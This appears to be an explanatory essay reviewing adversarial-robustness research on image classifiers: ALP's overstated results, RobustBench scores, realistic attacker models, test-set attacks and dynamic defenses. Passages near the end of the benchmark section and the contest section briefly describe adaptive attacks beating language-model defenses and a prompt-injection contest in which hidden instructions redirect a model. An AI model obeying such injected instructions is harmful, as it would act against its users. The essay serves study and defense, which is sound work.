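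ALP itself did better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, it kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for adversarial training on a half-and-half mix. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, adding ALP to training on attacked images raised adversarial accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% but lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. A second model released by the ALP team, this one for Tiny ImageNet, fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that ALP may help a little, but far less than its inventors had claimed. They couldn't tell whether the small gains were real or came from a distorted loss surface.

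Several recommendations in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guide that Goodfellow co-wrote with Nicholas Carlini and others, address what went wrong with ALP. Carlini and colleagues advised researchers to double the number of attack steps and check that the attack does no better, try different step sizes and starting points, avoid relying on the attack used in training, and release the same model they evaluated. They cited Engstrom's paper when they warned that testing with only a few steps takes much more care. They also warned against treating the list as a guarantee, since a useless defense could pass every check.

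### Where image defenses stand now

Researchers now have a common test in RobustBench, a public leaderboard that evaluates each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's 186 robust models with ordinary image classifiers. The table below shows the most robust model in each category. The last column applies Goodfellow's break-even rule to Bunzel's figures, on the assumption that the best ordinary model misclassifies every attacked image.

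| Test and attack limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, clean | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% | 4% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 32% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 16% |

The best ImageNet score is not comparable with the one the ALP paper claimed. It is more than twice as high, but it was measured against an attacker who could change each pixel only a quarter as much. Part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, the average loss fell from 17.9 points to 8.5. Progress on the leaderboard may have slowed, since its newest model dates from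 2024.

The scores seem more reliable than they were in 2018. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists results for other ImageNet models from RobustBench under both a 100-step PGD attack and AutoAttack. In eleven of these comparisons, accuracy was 2 to 6 points lower under AutoAttack, with one model falling from 48.4% to 42.4%. AutoAttack still finds errors that PGD misses, but these drops are far smaller than the collapse in accuracy of the released ALP models.

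Goodfellow's diagnosis has held up better than his choice of defense. The models on Bunzel's list all use adversarial training, so the leading models are still trained directly on the kind of attack the benchmark uses. Their robustness also still depends on the chosen norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes tests of ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench under the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms, and reports that using several norms reveals worst-case failures that a single-norm test misses.

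Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Position* that even the toy game, robustness within norm balls, remains "largely unsolved to this day" and that many evaluations still lack rigor. Defenses for language models have followed the same pattern. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attackers could beat 12 recent defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

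## What research did he propose, and what came of it?

Goodfellow ended the lecture by proposing that researchers look for defenses that don't train on the benchmark, study attackers and problems more realistic than the norm ball, and pursue security goals separate from accuracy.

### Indirect defenses

Goodfellow wanted methods that make a model more robust without optimizing its error rate under any attack. He thought these were the most likely to generalize beyond a single kind of attack, because a method that never uses a particular attack model can't overfit to it.

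He knew of only three such methods: clean logit pairing, logit squeezing and label smoothing. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the right class from a probability of 1 to something like 0.9 and spreads the rest over the other classes. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing failed within months, when Mosbach and colleagues cut the accuracy of models trained with them to about 5% or less on MNIST.

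That failure doesn't refute Goodfellow's argument, because the two methods had almost no robustness to carry over to other attacks. But it does expose a risk he hadn't mentioned. An indirect defense can also mask gradients, and so score well without being robust. The leading image defenses still use adversarial training, the direct approach he hoped to replace.

### More realistic attackers

Goodfellow's second proposal was to add attack models other than norm balls, work on messy real problems as well as clean toy ones, and study areas other than vision. He also wanted new kinds of proof, though he didn't suggest any. Certified defenses relied on local smoothness, in that they showed the model's output can't change much close to an input whose label is known.

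Two months later, Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, examined which attackers are realistic. They sorted attackers by which inputs they are free to send, and looked for a real system to illustrate each case.

| What the attacker may send | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
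| Anything that looks like a real input to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past both cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Gilmer's team found no convincing case in which an attacker's change had to be undetectable, although well over fifty recent papers had used rules close to that requirement. People watching a pirated boxing match want to see the fight, and they don't mind if the pirate has cropped the picture or put a wide border around it. Spammers can write a message from scratch. In many of the cases the team considered, a less noticeable change would help the attacker, but an obvious one could still be used if necessary.

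They also examined those papers' motivating examples. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines gains little from a license plate that fools only the software, since a person may review the photograph. A spray that makes the plate unreadable to everyone would work better.

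To show how little the norm-ball rules cover, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST classifier from Mądry's group, which nobody had broken within its L-infinity limit of 0.3. They let the attacker freely change the background, meaning every pixel more than two steps from a bright one. The digits remained readable, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. In a second test, they drew a line across each digit at a random angle. The attacker needed no knowledge of the model and a median of six tries to cause a mistake. Mądry's group had never claimed robustness to such changes, and Gilmer's team called the first result unsurprising. Still, someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter could make changes like these, so robustness within the norm ball is weak evidence that a filter would stop them.

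Gilmer's team recommended testing a defense on types of change that its designers had left out of training. They also pointed out that the best protection may lie outside the classifier. A voice assistant, for example, can notify its owner whenever it receives a command.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, proposed a contest without the norm ball. They calculated that the balls around ImageNet's test images cover an extremely small share of all possible images. If a pixel has 256 possible values and the attacker can reach at most 32 of them, one ball around a 229-by-229-pixel image contains no more than (1/8)^52,441 of the possible images.

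The task was to tell birds from bicycles. Defenders would publish their model and its code, and attackers could then submit any picture. At least three human judges would check each picture. An attack would count only if all of them were certain whether it showed a bird or a bicycle and the model confidently gave the other answer. The model could abstain, but to stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the rules required perfect accuracy on at least 80% of a private set of clean images. A single confident mistake would defeat a defense, and the first defense to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

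This design had two advantages over the toy game. Human judges replaced the copied labels, and the attackers moved second, with full knowledge of the model. Because people had to look at every attack, the organizers limited each team to ten attacks a day.

Models first faced three fixed attacks in a warm-up. Brown and colleagues expected it to attract defenses that beat only those attacks, and they built one themselves to show this. Their defense added random noise to the image and rounded the model's output to 0 or 1, which completely stopped both attacks that changed individual pixels.

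According to the project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet got 1.6% and 4.0% of the images right under the two pixel attacks. An entry from January 2019 reached 95% or more on all three attacks, and one that Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted in December 2019 scored 100%, though on the part of the project that its designers trusted least. Each model could abstain on 20% of the images. The organizers wrote that they were verifying the December entry and preparing to launch the full contest. That notice was still there in November 2025, and the project's listing in a directory of open-source projects, Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, dates the last change to the code to September 2020. The full contest therefore seems never to have started.

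Researchers have since run contests with adaptive attackers on problems other than vision. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a contest in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Teams attacked two language models protected by several defenses, separately and in combination, and earned extra points for breaking defenses that few others had broken. The contest drew 621 registrations and offered $10,000 in prizes. It is much closer to what Goodfellow had asked for than the norm ball is, because the attackers wrote their own inputs and could adapt them to each defense.

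### Which errors matter for security?

Research on adversarial examples and ordinary machine learning had seemed to have the same aim, which was to make the model better. Goodfellow's third proposal was that security also needs goals of its own. He imagined two models with the same error volume, meaning that they are wrong on equally large parts of the space of possible inputs. For security, he would prefer a model that has these properties:

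- It is less confident when it is wrong.
- Its mistakes are harder to find.
- It behaves randomly, so that it doesn't keep making the same mistake on the same input.
- Its mistakes are worth less to the attacker or cost the defender less.
- An attacker has more trouble copying it by sending queries.
- Attacks made for related models are less likely to transfer to it.

His co-authors on the July paper put more weight on the number of errors. Gilmer and colleagues argued that if nobody knows what the attacker can do, a classifier that is wrong on more of the input space should only be easier to attack. They also objected to defenses that lower accuracy on clean images, because the added errors make it easier to find one to repeat in a test set attack. They cited a proof that, on one artificial dataset, even a tiny test error puts most inputs close to a mistake. An attacker could reliably find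 errors on that dataset even when the model was wrong on fewer than one input in 100 million. A defender can make the model more robust there only by greatly reducing its test error, though nobody had shown the same for images.

In a section of the paper that carries his name, Goodfellow disagreed, writing that the volume of errors is irrelevant in most cases. How often a model encounters inputs it gets wrong matters in ordinary machine learning, while in security it also matters whether the errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared with other models. For example, the inputs produced by the fast gradient sign method occupy zero volume, yet most undefended models get them wrong with very high probability, and an attacker knows exactly how to compute them. A defender could remove errors from a large part of the input space without fixing these.

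He also thought that researchers should accept some loss of accuracy on clean inputs if they expected attacks to be frequent enough to justify it, as in his break-even calculation for ALP. He considered it unrealistic to assume that an attacker would never appear or would always be there.

### The test set attack

In *A Research Agenda* (2019), Goodfellow used the test set attack to argue that reducing errors can't be enough. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on a share r of natural inputs and the attacker can send m inputs in total. The attacker sends new images until the classifier makes a mistake, which takes 1/r tries on average, and repeats that image from then on. He estimated the resulting error rate as

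r̃ = (m − 1/r) / m

If the classifier has a 2% error rate and the attacker submits 10,000 inputs, the attacker needs about 50 tries to find a mistake and then causes 9,950 more. Counting the first, the classifier is wrong 99.51% of the time. Halving its ordinary error rate to 1% would only lower this to 99.01%. Adversarial training doesn't help either, since it generally doesn't reduce errors on natural images and often adds some.

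Goodfellow calculated that a classifier would need an ordinary error rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 to keep the total at 5%. That rate is too high, because his formula uses the average number of tries and doesn't account for attackers who find a mistake early. At 1 in 10,000, an attacker has about a 63% chance of finding a mistake within 10,000 tries, and the average total error rate is about 37%. Keeping the total at 5% would require an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 100,000. This correction strengthens his conclusion, since he already believed that many tasks contain enough ambiguous inputs to keep even the best possible classifier's error rate well above 1 in 10,000.

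A model that answers at random does better, but if its probabilities for each input are fixed, it can't guarantee an error rate below 50% unless the correct class is the most likely answer for every input. When another class is at least as likely, the correct class has a probability of at most 50%, so an attacker who finds such an input and keeps sending it will cause an error at least half the time. The randomness makes these inputs harder to find, since a single wrong answer may be a fluke and the attacker has to track how often each input fails. Letting the model abstain according to a fixed rule doesn't solve the problem unless the rule catches every mistake.

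Targeted attacks are harder. If mistakes are spread evenly over ten classes, only about a tenth of them give the attacker the desired label, so a 2% error rate means about 500 tries instead of 50. The simple version of the attack is hopeless in speech recognition, where every possible sentence is a separate output.

How much the attack matters also depends on what the attacker risks by failing. Goodfellow contrasted someone who tests trick glasses at a guarded entrance with someone who tries to spread a fake image. The first risks arrest on each try, so a low error rate is a deterrent. The second can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts until one gets past the detector, so 99% accuracy gives little protection, and the detector's approval may make the fake more credible. Gilmer's emphasis on the error rate therefore suits the guarded entrance, while Goodfellow's concern about repeated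 mistakes suits the fake-image detector.

### Models that change after deployment

Goodfellow argued that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" once an attacker has found a weak point, so a successful defense would have to keep changing while in use. Developers usually leave a model's parameters alone after training and testing it, because further training can ruin a model that worked. In 2019, Goodfellow gave an invited talk titled *The case for dynamic defenses against adversarial examples* at a workshop on safe machine learning.

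His simplest example was a classifier that remembers every input and abstains when it sees one again. An attacker can then exploit each mistake only once, so on average the attacker gets wrong answers no more often than the ordinary error rate, which is 2% rather than 99.5%. Abstaining does little harm in a spam filter, which can treat a doubtful message as spam, but it causes trouble when two people receive the same legitimate e-mail and both run it through the filter.

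An attacker can get around the memory by adding a little noise each time they resend an input. The defender can respond by rejecting inputs that nearly match an earlier one, and Goodfellow didn't try to work out which side would win. An attacker with white-box access can defeat the defense completely by searching a private copy of the model for 10,000 different mistakes and sending each one once, for an error rate of 100%. If the model ordinarily gets 2% of images wrong, the attacker would have to screen about 500,000 images to find that many mistakes. Goodfellow hoped that a better defense could change so unpredictably that the attacker's copy would soon be out of date.

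He presented the memory defense as an impractical demonstration. He doubted that changing the model would be enough by itself and expected to need several mechanisms together, warning that adding one might show no benefit until the others were in place. For example, a model could abstain near the boundary between two classes, where it has little room to vary its answers without making mistakes. It could also ask people to label suspicious inputs. Limiting the number of queries would give the model time to change before an attacker found a weakness.

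Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) cited Goodfellow's agenda in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* and noted that he hadn't developed a specific defense. Their defense, dent, adjusts a small part of the model and smooths the input to make the model more confident in its answers. It does this during testing, so the defender acts after the attacker. On CIFAR-10, dent raised one adversarially trained model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.5% to 74.7%, and a version with separate adjustments for each image reached 82.3%.

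These figures may not be reliable, because AutoAttack wasn't designed for defenses that adapt during testing, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues pointed out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). (Evan Shelhamer worked on both papers.) The team designed suitable attacks for nine other such defenses and found that all nine papers had overstated the defenses' robustness. Four of the defenses made the underlying model weaker and one made no difference. The other four helped, but only with models that had started at 7.7% accuracy or less. The largest drop was from a published 65.07% to 12.6%. Another defense fell from 51.02% to 3.7%, although it took 518 times as long to run as the model alone. Later work such as *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) accepted the team's conclusion that these methods don't really compete with fixed defenses.

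The results are discouraging, but they don't settle whether Goodfellow's idea can work. Croce and colleagues tested whether a model can adapt to each image altered within a norm ball, while Goodfellow was worried about an attacker who repeats a successful attack. Dent doesn't prevent such repetition, because it resets its adjustments after every batch of images. An attacker who controls a whole batch could resend it and get the same answers.

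### Reasons other than security

Gilmer and colleagues suggested that researchers who study small perturbations should present their work as a contribution to machine learning and drop the claim that it improves security. Goodfellow added in a footnote that such basic research may later help with security.

He had already given other reasons for the research in his lecture. Adversarial training had once improved accuracy on ordinary test images, although Goodfellow described this benefit as temporary. He was more confident about semi-supervised learning, where only some of the training examples have labels. Virtual adversarial training looks for the small change to an input that most alters the model's prediction, then trains the model to make the same prediction with or without that change. This requires no label, and the method had performed best in a thorough comparison published in 2018.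 Adversarial examples might also help explain human vision, since some can mislead people who see them only briefly.

Goodfellow's broadest reason for studying adversarial examples drew on the story of Clever Hans, the horse that answered questions by reading its questioner's body language. A model can likewise learn a shortcut instead of the intended task, and still score well if the shortcut also works on the test. Adversarial examples can expose the shortcut, and Goodfellow hoped that studying them would help researchers build algorithms that actually understand their tasks.
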